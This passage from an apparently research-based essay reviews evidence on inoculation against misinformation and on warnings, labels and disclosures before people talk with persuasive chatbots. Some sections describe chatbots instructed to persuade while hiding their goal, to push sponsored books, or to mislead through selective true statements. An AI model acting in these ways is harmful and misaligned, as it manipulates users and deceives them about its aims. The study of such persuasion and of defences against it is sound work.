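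The benefit was clear for education but not for antibiotics. Belief about antibiotics dropped 1.06 points with refutation and 1.40 without any defence, a difference that could be due to chance. Following the original procedure, the researchers measured belief only after the defence. They then excluded 188 people who scored below 10 on either belief. If reading about the objections had led some students to give up a belief, those students would be missing from the result.

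### What the warning and the refutation do

Inoculation has two active parts, which psychologists call threat and refutation in advance. Threat is a person's awareness that their belief is open to attack, and it can come from an explicit warning or from meeting an objection they hadn't expected. Refutation in advance, which a forewarning lacks, gives them a weakened form of the attack and an answer to it.

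*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) uses the phrase "mental antibodies" for what this produces, but researchers disagree about what these antibodies are. Suppose someone has inoculated the voter against the example of a city where rents fell after a zoning reform. There are three main explanations of why she might later resist the chatbot:

- Counterarguing: she has started to think of objections, including some that nobody gave her.
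- Motivation: she wants to defend her view, so she examines what the chatbot tells her more closely.
- Memory: she recognises the example and recalls what was wrong with it.

If the protection comes mostly from memory, it should be strongest against arguments people have already seen and fade as they forget them. If it comes mostly from counterarguing, it should extend to new arguments and might even grow for a few days. McGuire's results fit the memory explanation when the attack came immediately and the counterarguing explanation when it came later.

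Inoculation can also be passive or active. In passive inoculation, people get the refutation from a text or video, while in active inoculation they produce some of the material themselves. McGuire and Papageorgis had some students write their defences and others read them, and according to Fransen and colleagues the choice made no difference to the results. Active inoculation nevertheless returned decades later as games.

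### From truisms to contested beliefs

McGuire doubted that all his findings would apply to controversial beliefs. An opponent of denser housing already knows that other people disagree with her, so she learns less from a warning than a student did who had never heard an argument against toothbrushing. He expected supporting arguments to be more useful for such beliefs, because people would see why they needed them. But at least one early test, by Szybillo and Heslin (1973) in *Resistance to Persuasion*, found that refutation still gave more protection than supporting arguments on a controversial marketing issue.

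Even the original truisms have become controversial. When Fransen and colleagues tested them on 56 students, average scores ranged from 6.25 to 11.73 out of 15, all below the 13 the researchers required for a truism.

Inoculation also serves a different purpose when people disagree. Everyone already accepts a truism, so the aim is to protect that belief. On a contested subject, some of the audience already hold the view that the message attacks. Researchers call inoculating these people therapeutic inoculation, but it is ordinary persuasion because it tries to change their minds. A campaign that "inoculated" a divided town against the case for denser housing would be defending the beliefs of one half and trying to change those of the other.

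Misinformation researchers have mostly refuted false claims in advance or taught people to recognise techniques that misinformation often uses, rather than asking people to defend a belief of their own. They argue for acting early because corrections come too late. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025) notes that fact checks often fail to reach the people most vulnerable to a falsehood, and that false information can keep influencing people after a successful correction.

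Claim-based inoculation might tell a voter why a particular figure about rents is misleading. Technique-based inoculation might show her how advertisers pick favourable results, in the hope that she notices when someone does the same with rents. There are far more misleading claims than ways of misleading people, so a lesson about a technique could be useful much more often.

Teaching people about manipulation techniques may also be weaker than inoculating them against specific claims. Fransen and colleagues object that it leaves out an essential part of McGuire's method, which was to make people think about their reasons for a particular belief. Someone can notice that a message is manipulative and still half believe it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis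 of many studies in which claim-based inoculation had larger effects.

### Games and short videos

In the online game Bad News, players learn about six misinformation techniques, such as conspiratorial reasoning and polarising language, by using them. They play someone who spreads misinformation on a simulated social network, with examples silly enough to make the tricks obvious. Maertens and colleagues had 674 people play Bad News or do something unrelated. Those who had just played rated misleading posts as about 0.78 standard deviations less reliable than the control group did, which is a large effect. Because this result covers only misleading posts, it doesn't show whether players had become better judges or just more suspicious.

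A video reaches more people than a game because viewers don't have to decide to play a game. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022) made five short videos about common manipulation techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options), scapegoating and personal attacks. The videos helped people recognise the techniques in six controlled experiments with 6,464 participants and in a field study on YouTube with 22,632.

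The YouTube study ran the videos as advertisements and gave viewers a quiz question within 24 hours. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the average improvement in recognising the technique at about 5 to 10%. Google, whose research unit Jigsaw helped make the videos, has since shown these and similar ones to hundreds of millions of people.

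A Jigsaw-funded study in the same paper found a much larger gain on Instagram. The researchers showed a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. Its example was an invented headline that linked yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, some users saw another invented headline and had to say whether it was fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of the 403 respondents who had watched the video, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the 403 in the control group.

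This gain of 21 percentage points is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing would be right half the time. The control group scored below that, and the people who watched the video scored only a little above it. The quiz had only one question, on the technique the video had just illustrated, so some viewers may have chosen the answer that sounded familiar.

The two groups were also selected differently. The researchers used birth months to set aside a control group, which is close to random, but the other group included only users who had watched at least half of the video, or 12% of the people it reached. People who watch ten seconds on emotional manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than the average user. Even if the video caused the whole gain, the average improvement across everyone it reached would be about 2.6 points, assuming it did nothing for people who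 scrolled past it.

Still, the advertising cost only about $7,300, at the campaign's price of $8.25 for every thousand times the video appeared. That is 16 cents for each person who watched at least half of it. A government could afford to repeat such a campaign often, even if the true effect were a small fraction of 21 points.

Five months later, the researchers asked the two groups again. In the video group, 66.4% answered correctly, compared with 44.0% in the control group, so the gap was still about 22 points. Only 244 people in the video group answered this time, and most of them probably hadn't answered the first quiz, so the figures don't show how well any particular person remembered the lesson. The most motivated viewers may also have been the most likely to reply.

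Outside a quiz, nobody prompts people to look for manipulation. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined whether inoculated people notice emotional manipulation unprompted and stop engaging with it. As the title indicates, inoculation had only a limited effect. The voter would face the same difficulty with a chatbot, since she would have to remember the lesson while thinking about rents.

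### Election prebunks written by an AI

A practical problem with claim-based inoculation is that someone must write a new refutation for every claim. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the refutations. In August 2024, before the American presidential election, they recruited 4,293 registered voters and assigned each one of five rumours, such as that voting machines had been hacked or that the voter rolls were full of fraudulent entries. Half the voters read a short article by Claude refuting their rumour, and the other half read one about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart.

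On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read about remote work and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read the refutation. The difference of about half a point was smaller a week later but still detectable. It was similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents. The refutation also made people about 0.19 points more confident that the country's votes would be counted accurately, but this effect disappeared within the week.

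Most of the refutation's benefit came from keeping the Breitbart article from persuading people. The article about voter rolls raised belief by 1.01 points without the refutation and by 0.05 with it. The article about suspicious late changes in the vote count didn't persuade people even without the refutation.

The researchers gave Claude the article it had to refute, an advantage that real campaigns often lack. They also gave it facts about election security from a government website. McGuire's refutations worked best under similar conditions, when the attack repeated objections he had already answered. Election rumours tend to return in familiar forms, so refuting last year's version may help, but the experiment doesn't test that.

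Linegar and colleagues conclude that the refutations need no human editing. They revised their instructions to Claude until they were satisfied with its article on voter fraud, then reused the instructions for the other four rumours. They found no sign that the unreviewed articles worked less well, but the articles addressed different rumours, some of which may be easier to refute. The study does establish that a model can produce a useful refutation in moments. Linegar and colleagues suggest that chatbots could also deliver such refutations.

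### How quickly the protection fades

Maertens and colleagues measured how long inoculation lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people. The text-based experiment was about the scientific consensus on climate change. After reading a misleading petition, people who hadn't been warned lowered their estimate of the share of scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming from 84% to 80%. People who had read an inoculation text before the petition raised theirs from 85% to 92%, so they had evidently learned something from the text as well as being protected by it.

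The next table gives the effect of each kind of inoculation in standard deviations. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers judged the text by participants' estimates of the consensus, the game by their ratings of misleading posts, and the video by their ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

| Inoculation | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
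|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate consensus | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly zero | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not reported here | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text had lost about half of its effect within eight days. This fits the usual pattern of forgetting, which is fastest at the beginning, and counts against McGuire's idea that protection needs time to develop. The video's effect lasted longer, although Maertens and colleagues also say the effects of videos fade within two weeks without reinforcement. One possible reason for the difference is that answering questions straight after a video helps people remember it, which would make the effect last longer in an experiment than after an ordinary advertisement.

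A booster is a second treatment that renews the first, and the researchers gave theirs after eight or nine days. Repeating the climate text seemed to help, though the difference between one reading and two could be chance. For the video, the effect after 29 days was 0.23 for people who got no booster, 0.25 for those who saw the original again, 0.26 for those who were reminded of the danger of misinformation without a new explanation of the technique, and 0.44 for those who got the explanation without any mention of the danger.

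Maertens and colleagues conclude that how long inoculation lasts depends mostly on memory, and that motivation helps people remember. In all three formats, people who remembered more of the lesson resisted manipulation better. But repeating the original video, which improved people's memory of it slightly more than the explanatory booster did, added almost nothing to their ability to spot manipulation. Playing a second game also improved memory without clearly improving the final ratings. Perhaps people need to remember how to apply the lesson, which multiple-choice questions about its content don't measure.

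The results also don't rule out a role for motivation. The video about the danger of misinformation didn't make people measurably more motivated to resist it, so the experiment can't show what greater motivation would do. It does suggest that frightening people about persuasive AI without teaching them anything would be a poor use of a second advertisement.

### Where the vaccine analogy breaks down

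Several of these findings fit the comparison with vaccines. A small, harmless exposure prepares people for a stronger one, and the protection can extend to related threats but wears off unless it is renewed. Maertens and colleagues warn against taking the comparison further, since psychological inoculation protects less than most vaccines and for a shorter time.

The more serious difference is that losing an argument, unlike catching measles, often leaves people better off. McGuire defended students' belief that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year, which doctors have long since stopped recommending for healthy people. If the effect of his refutations had lasted, students would have been slower to accept the change.

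McGuire wrote his passages as propaganda, with no particular regard for the evidence, and they still worked. He told the students this at the end. Inoculation is therefore what Scott Alexander calls a symmetric weapon, one that people can use to protect false beliefs as well as true ones. A tobacco company could warn smokers that doctors will try to scare them, then present a weak version of the evidence on cancer and refute it. An AI that can write prebunks against election rumours in moments could write messages like this just as fast.

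A weakened argument can also mislead in a way that a weakened virus doesn't. A vaccine works because the weakened virus shares the features that the immune system recognises in the full-strength one, but a bad argument for a conclusion may have little in common with the best one. Suppose a housing campaign tells a voter that some people oppose new flats because they dislike change, and explains why that is a poor reason. If a neighbour later shows her a careful study of the local drains as a reason to oppose the flats, she may dismiss the study because she thinks she has already heard the case against them.

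Teaching people to recognize a manipulation technique, instead of defending a particular belief, avoids part of this problem, provided the technique is a reliable sign of a bad argument. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that a message can be emotionally charged without being fallacious, but reply that its author could always present the same content without exploiting people's feelings. That doesn't help a viewer judge the message she actually sees, which may be a fair warning.

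The existing lessons are also poorly suited to chatbots. None of the five YouTube videos covered paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A more suitable lesson might describe a restaurant that advertises eight glowing reviews, and teach people to ask how many reviews it received in total.

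## Whether inoculation improves judgement or only spreads distrust

A lesson about a restaurant's selective reviews might teach people to notice selective evidence, or it might only make them suspicious of restaurants. Premise 4 of the case for inoculation holds that the added resistance falls mainly on misleading influence, which is true only if lessons like this do more than raise suspicion. Researchers have tested this mostly on headlines and social media posts, and they disagree, partly because they have measured different things.

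### Two ways to catch more misleading posts

Suppose people sort honest posts from misleading ones before and after taking one of two training programmes. The percentages are invented.

| | Misleading posts flagged | Honest posts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| After Programme A | 75% | 30% | 1.20 |
| After Programme B | 75% | 46% | 0.77 |

Both programmes raise the share of misleading posts that people flag from 60% to 75%, so they would get the same score on a test that showed only misleading posts. But people who took Programme B also flag many more honest posts, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling misleading posts from honest ones.

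The last column comes from signal detection theory, which Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will never miss one, but this doesn't show skill at telling aircraft from other blips. The theory separates discernment from response bias, which here means a general readiness to call posts misleading.

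It assumes that each post arouses some degree of suspicion, and that readers flag a post when their suspicion passes a threshold. Misleading posts arouse more suspicion on average, but some honest posts look worse than some misleading ones. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of post, and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Before training, readers flag 60% of misleading posts, so their threshold must lie 0.253 standard deviations below the average misleading post. They flag 30% of honest posts, so it must lie 0.524 above the average honest one. The distance between the averages is therefore

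0.253 + 0.524 ≈ 0.78.

The sum is 0.674 + 0.524 ≈ 1.20 for Programme A and 0.674 + 0.100 ≈ 0.77 for Programme B. Programme A moves the averages apart, while Programme B only lowers the threshold.

How much harm Programme B does depends on how much of what people usually read is misleading. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 100 of them misleading, its graduates would catch 15 more misleading posts than before and wrongly flag 144 more honest ones. One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that disbelieving the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. In their example, people who reject good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines endanger themselves and others, while the main risk from people who blame the disease on 5G towers is damage to the towers.

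Many studies of inoculation can't distinguish a programme that improves judgement from one that only spreads distrust. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies, of which 31 reported how far people believed misinformation but only 12 reported how well they told it from real information. (Critics of this analysis include Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.) In the Instagram quiz on fearmongering, van der Linden and colleagues likewise tested people on a manipulative headline but never on an honest one.

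### What the games changed

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five papers on two inoculation games, Bad News and Go Viral! (a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation). Players had rated true and false news items before and after playing. One paper left the ratings of true items out of its main analysis, and another didn't report them.

Because the ratings were on a seven-point scale, the reanalysis used a measure of discernment other than d′. This measure is roughly the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true item as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Response bias runs from −1 to 1, and a higher number means people call more news false. The table gives some of the results.

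| Experiment | Group | Discernment, before and after | Response bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 players | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 players | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| | 102 controls | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Bad News, 2021 | 58 players | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| | 60 controls | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| Go Viral!, 2021 | 151 players | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
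| | 235 controls | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games mainly made players call more news false, whether it was true or not. On that reading, the games worked like Programme B.

The results are somewhat more favourable to the games than that. The reanalysis has eight sets of results for players, and discernment rose in seven and stayed level in the other. No gain exceeded 0.03, and one control group improved by 0.02 without playing either inoculation game. We would expect roughly this pattern if the games produced a small real improvement that groups of 50 or 100 people are too small to detect reliably.

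A shift in response bias also doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust honest news. By the formula used in the reanalysis, Programme A would move response bias from −0.22 to 0.13 because its graduates flag more posts overall, even though they treat honest posts exactly as they did before. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham acknowledge in a footnote that their measure can move in this way. To tell whether a game bred distrust, we have to look directly at the ratings of true news. In the 2019 experiment, by far the largest, those ratings hardly changed while belief in the false items fell, which looks more like Programme A. But that experiment had no control group and used only two true items and three false ones. The researchers wrote the false items themselves, each to illustrate a technique that the game teaches.

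Four research teams found more damaging evidence when they repeated the 2020 experiment with a larger number of true tweets. In all four studies, playing Bad News lowered belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones.

### The reply

The psychologists who developed these lessons responded with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news, and neither increased response bias. According to Stafford, inoculated people did better than the control groups at every level of general suspicion, so the improvement can't be a by-product of flagging more news as unreliable.

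Stafford finds this persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the experiments shared a flaw, combining them would preserve it. He admits he doesn't know of one, but suggests that the false items may have had unrealistically clear signs of being false. The 2019 survey had something like this flaw. If every false item in a test uses a technique from the lesson, and no true item does, people can improve their scores just by recognising the technique. They may do no better on ordinary news, where true and false items don't differ so neatly.

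The analysis and the four replications could both be right. The replications tested only the game Bad News, while the analysis also included videos, and a short video about one technique may teach something different from fifteen minutes of pretending to spread lies. But for Bad News, the independent evidence conflicts with the analysis, and it deserves more weight than its size suggests because it came from people with less at stake in the result.

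### Distrust from other remedies

Stafford cites *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) as independent evidence that inoculation breeds distrust. Its experiments tested fact-checks, advice on judging the news, and news coverage of misinformation, rather than inoculation. The results are still relevant because governments and schools are likely to combine such measures with inoculation, and because ordinary talk about misinformation may have some of the same effects.

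Hoes and colleagues showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts, then asked them to rate the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a scale from 1 to 4. The table gives the changes in the United States, compared with a control group.

| What people saw | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
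| Fact-check focused on the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same, with a note that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Only the fact-checks made Americans better at telling true statements from false ones. None of the interventions did so in Poland, where news coverage without the reassuring note made people worse at it. None of the effects was clear in Hong Kong. The most discouraging result came from the tips for spotting biased news, which lowered Americans' belief in true statements and had no clear effect on their belief in false ones. The tips for spotting fake news, which are closer to technique-based inoculation, caused no clear loss of belief in true statements in either the United States or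 Poland.

When Hoes and colleagues contacted the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. A single post probably doesn't leave anyone permanently cynical, but people hear about misinformation more than once, and nobody knows what years of such messages do. The results also depend a good deal on which true statements the researchers chose, since there were only three.

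In their consensus statement on health misinformation, van der Linden and colleagues grant that any intervention may make people somewhat more sceptical of the news. They add that this could be an artefact of study design, for instance when a study shows people more false items than true ones. This is plausible for some experiments, because someone who has just learned to spot manipulation and then sees a feed of mostly manipulative posts might sensibly suspect the next one too. But the participants in the study by Hoes and colleagues saw more true statements than false ones, so this can't explain why they doubted the true ones.

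Even a little extra doubt matters because people don't start out gullible. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined studies of how people judge news and found that people erred towards scepticism. They conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news. Most campaigns against misinformation try to do the latter.

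### Spotting a technique isn't spotting a falsehood

The inoculation videos help people recognise manipulation techniques. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they also help people judge what is true. Its five studies, with 7,286 participants, used true and false headlines based on real news and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation made people better at recognising it but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The team included Stephan Lewandowsky, who had also worked on the YouTube videos and on the analysis by Simchon and colleagues, so the finding didn't come only from hostile critics.

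Suppose that 100 of 1,000 headlines are false, and that 65% of the false headlines and 50% of the true ones appeal to emotion. Then 65 false headlines and 450 true ones are emotional, so about 13% of the emotional headlines are false, compared with 10% of all headlines. A reader who spotted every emotional appeal would still know very little about which headlines to believe. If she rejected all the emotional ones, she would reject half of the true headlines and keep 35 of the false ones.

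The 65% comes from claims that professional fact-checkers chose to examine. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 of these claims, in 51 languages. Most of the claims were false or misleading, and about 65% contained emotional appeals. Appeals to authority were equally common. The 50% for true headlines is a guess, and the usefulness of the lesson depends on it. Citing an expert is a warning sign only if true claims do it less often than false ones, and sound medical advice routinely cites experts.

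Emotional wording may not make false claims more believable. For *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote calm and emotional versions of the same false claims. In two experiments with about 1,000 people each, participants believed the emotional versions less. In another experiment, 509 people rated their belief in real headlines, some true and some false, on a six-point scale. Emotional wording lowered belief in the false headlines by 0.35 points and in the true ones by 0.14.

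People already discount emotional language, especially when the claim is false. With equal numbers of true and false headlines, this makes their beliefs more accurate overall. But the accuracy lost on each true headline is two-fifths of the accuracy gained on each false one, so once true headlines outnumber false ones by more than 2.5 to 1, the discounting makes beliefs less accurate overall. Phillips and colleagues think most people see more true content than false. If so, a video that teaches people to be more suspicious of emotional language might make their judgement worse.

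They found a similar pattern on the social network X, where users write notes to correct or add context to other people's posts. Notes with more emotional language were less likely to be rated "helpful". The difference could have other causes, since nobody assigned the wording at random, but it suggests that an angry correction may convince fewer people than a neutral one. Posts with more emotional language, however, got more likes and shares. Emotional language seems to attract attention better than it persuades, so a lesson about it might still help people decide what to share.

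Some techniques are better signs of a bad argument than others. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) tested videos about several fallacies, including the straw man (misrepresenting an opponent's position to make it easier to attack) and moving the goalposts (demanding new evidence whenever somebody meets the old demand). All the videos helped people detect the fallacy in question, so they would all have passed a test of detection alone. But only the straw man video made people better at telling fallacious messages from sound ones, and the goalposts video seemed to make them distrust relevant messages in general.

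Selective resistance can also be very narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that favoured delaying action on climate change. It had no meaningful effect on their judgement of true statements from either side, which supports premise 4. But it also didn't help them judge false statements that favoured climate action. If the lesson had taught a general ability to recognise falsehoods, it should have helped with those too.

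### Lessons that protect belief in the truth

Pennycook and colleagues found that the emotional manipulation video helped people tell true headlines from false ones when it was combined with an accuracy prompt, which draws people's attention to whether what they are reading is true. People improved because they believed more of the true headlines. This fits Pfänder and Altay's finding that people have more room to improve in believing true headlines than in rejecting false ones.

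Practice on real news may help inoculation improve judgement. Players of the game Bad News spend their time on manipulative posts, so they get no practice in recognising trustworthy ones. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added exercises that told players whether their judgements were right. This improved discernment, mainly because people got better at recognising real news.

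Guo and colleagues tried telling people not to overapply the lesson. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. One group learned about 13 kinds of persuasion strategy, practised identifying them on three claims, and read a reminder that a claim isn't false just because it uses one of them. Everyone then rated 20 claims, 7 true and 13 false, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The full lesson widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, which could easily be chance. The gap grew by 0.42 points, give or take 0.39, on claims about unfamiliar topics and barely changed on familiar ones. The lesson didn't make people cynical, and neither did learning the strategies without the reminder or seeing only an accuracy prompt. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group.

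This is probably the most encouraging result for premise 4, because the researchers planned in advance to test whether the lesson reduced belief in true claims, and they used far more true claims than Hoes and colleagues. The result is still modest. People given the full lesson mentioned one of the strategies in only 4.1% of their explanations for rating false claims, compared with 1.3% for people who had no lesson. More people dropped out of the groups that had to study the strategies, so those who finished may have been unusually keen. Participants also reported their familiarity with each topic after the lesson, which could have affected their answers.

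The experiment can't show that the reminder was necessary, since people who didn't get it did no worse on true claims. But the reminder made a difference when language models stood in for people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating claims as various American adults, gave true claims an average of 5.26 without any lesson and 4.82 after learning the strategies, while its ratings of false claims didn't fall. With the reminder added, it rated true claims higher than before and false ones lower. A model is a poor substitute for a person, but the reminder is only one sentence long, so leaving it out seems an unnecessary risk.

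### From headlines to conversations

In tests with headlines and posts, premise 4 holds for some lessons but not others. The best lessons make people slightly more discerning without making them believe true claims any less, while Bad News, when tested by independent researchers, seems mostly to have made people suspicious. Anyone running a programme that relies on premise 4 would have to test how its own materials affect people's judgement of honest messages as well as misleading ones.

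A study of whether inoculation improves judgement would also have to test people in conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence for inoculation comes mainly from static media, whereas a chatbot mixes manipulative messages with helpful ones and people have to act on them as they arrive.

A more basic difficulty is that these studies test whether people can tell true headlines from false ones, but a chatbot can mislead without saying anything false. The housing chatbot does this by describing only the 8 favourable studies out of 20. Someone who believed each of its claims would score perfectly on discernment and still be badly misled. The accuracy prompt worked by increasing belief in true content, so it would not protect people from a persuader who uses true content to mislead. To test premise 4 on such a chatbot, researchers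 would need sound and misleading conversations about the same subject, made of equally accurate claims, and a standard for telling them apart.

Misleading messages may also be rarer in practice than in the invented example. When Akbulut and colleagues asked a chatbot only to help a simulated user decide, they found manipulative cues in 1.9% of its replies. Suppose those cues reliably marked misleading replies, and people flagged replies at the rates in the invented example. In 1,000 replies, graduates of Programme B would catch about 3 more misleading replies than before and wrongly flag about 157 more honest ones. Graduates of Programme A would also catch about 3 more, without wrongly flagging any more honest replies than before, but they would still flag about 294 honest replies while catching 14 misleading ones.

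## Warnings, disclosure and training against persuasive chatbots

In 2026, several teams began studying live conversations instead of headlines. They tested whether a warning, a label or a short lesson protects people who are about to talk with a persuasive chatbot. Some of the warnings halved the chatbot's effect, which is good evidence for premise 3, that preparation can make people more resistant. None of the experiments measured discernment directly, so we can only assess premise 4, that good arguments stay about as persuasive as before, by comparing experiments that differ in many other ways.

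### A general warning

Just before the conversation, Orchinik and Rand showed some participants a short paragraph about language models. It said that these models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. It didn't say whether this chatbot had such a prompt.

In the first of the two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. They then answered four questions about housing and chose whether $100 should go to a charity that opposes gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect on the combined score by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5, and the same warning reduced the shift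 in their views by 3.2 points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Some of them were also told which side the chatbot would take. The warning and this disclosure together reduced the shift by 3.5 points, which is not clearly better than the warning alone.

Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the shift in opinion by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The cut in persuasion may be larger, because the before-and-after changes include some drift towards the middle of the scale. Suppose answers move by 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, and 2 points of each shift are drift. Then the chatbot persuaded people by 6 points without the warning and 2 with it, so the warning removed two-thirds of the persuasion. The pooled benefit in absolute terms was modest, at about 2 points out of 100.

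The warnings lowered people's general trust in generative AI by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. Orchinik and Rand think this suggests that the protection was specific to political persuasion. But general trust in AI is a poor measure of willingness to accept a good argument. Someone could trust chatbots as much as before to fix a spreadsheet and still discount all their arguments about zoning, including the sound ones.

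The general warning applies equally to every chatbot, so a person who reads it before talking with a model that has no hidden instruction gets the same reason for doubt as the voter in the housing case.

### Why intent matters and identity doesn't

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested more specific notices on 1,500 British adults, each of whom talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no further notice. Another saw a card and a permanent banner with the European Union's label for AI-generated content. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which gave the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its goal.

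The chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw only the label. The sample was large enough to rule out the label changing the effect by more than 3.7 points in either direction. Among people who saw the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

The label failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI chatbot. Afterwards, 98 or 99% of each group correctly said that they had talked with one. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

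Persuasion knowledge theory, which the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright set out in 1994, explains why the instructions worked better. According to the theory, people gradually learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and they interpret a message differently when they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. For example, they examine a figure about falling rents more critically once they see it as something a campaign picked out for them rather than as helpful information. A notice should therefore make a difference only if it reveals an attempt that people would otherwise have missed. Learning that a chatbot is an AI doesn't reveal one, because an AI may have no aim beyond answering the question.

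Participants' own reports fit this account. Those who saw the instructions scored 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale of how aware they were that somebody had tried to persuade them. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and said they had argued back more. If Tomaino is right, people normally argue back less with machines than with each other. They weren't noticeably angrier, and they didn't protect themselves by leaving early, since they sent slightly more messages than the people who saw no notice. But the researchers asked these questions after measuring opinions, so the answers can't show that recognising the attempt made people resist it.

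The way the researchers introduced the conversations is harder to reconcile with the theory. Everybody had been told that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so even people who saw no notice had reason to expect one-sided arguments. Those who saw the chatbot's instructions mainly learned its method and that it had been ordered to conceal something. Perhaps they resisted because they had caught the campaign trying to deceive them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the disclosure as a whole and can't separate the effects of its parts. The distinction matters to honest advocates, because a campaign that had never told its chatbot to hide anything would have no such order to disclose and might lose much less than half of its persuasive effect.

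### Sponsored books

People can also know about an attempt to persuade them and still go along with it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". When a search page listed these books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot had instructions to promote them. The researchers told another group in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled each of these "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, about 6 points fewer than without the warning and labels, a difference that could be chance.

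People picking books at random would have chosen a sponsored one 20% of the time. The chatbot raised that rate by about 41 percentage points without the labels and about 36 with them, so the labels reduced its effect by 14%. The margins of error suggest that a reduction of more than 30% is unlikely, so the labels were clearly less effective than the political warnings.

One reason is that many people didn't take in the labels. The researchers later asked which books the chatbot had favoured and scored the answers for accuracy, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. People who had seen the labels averaged only 35%. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that 49% of participants noticed no advertising in a chatbot's replies even when they came with a disclosure.

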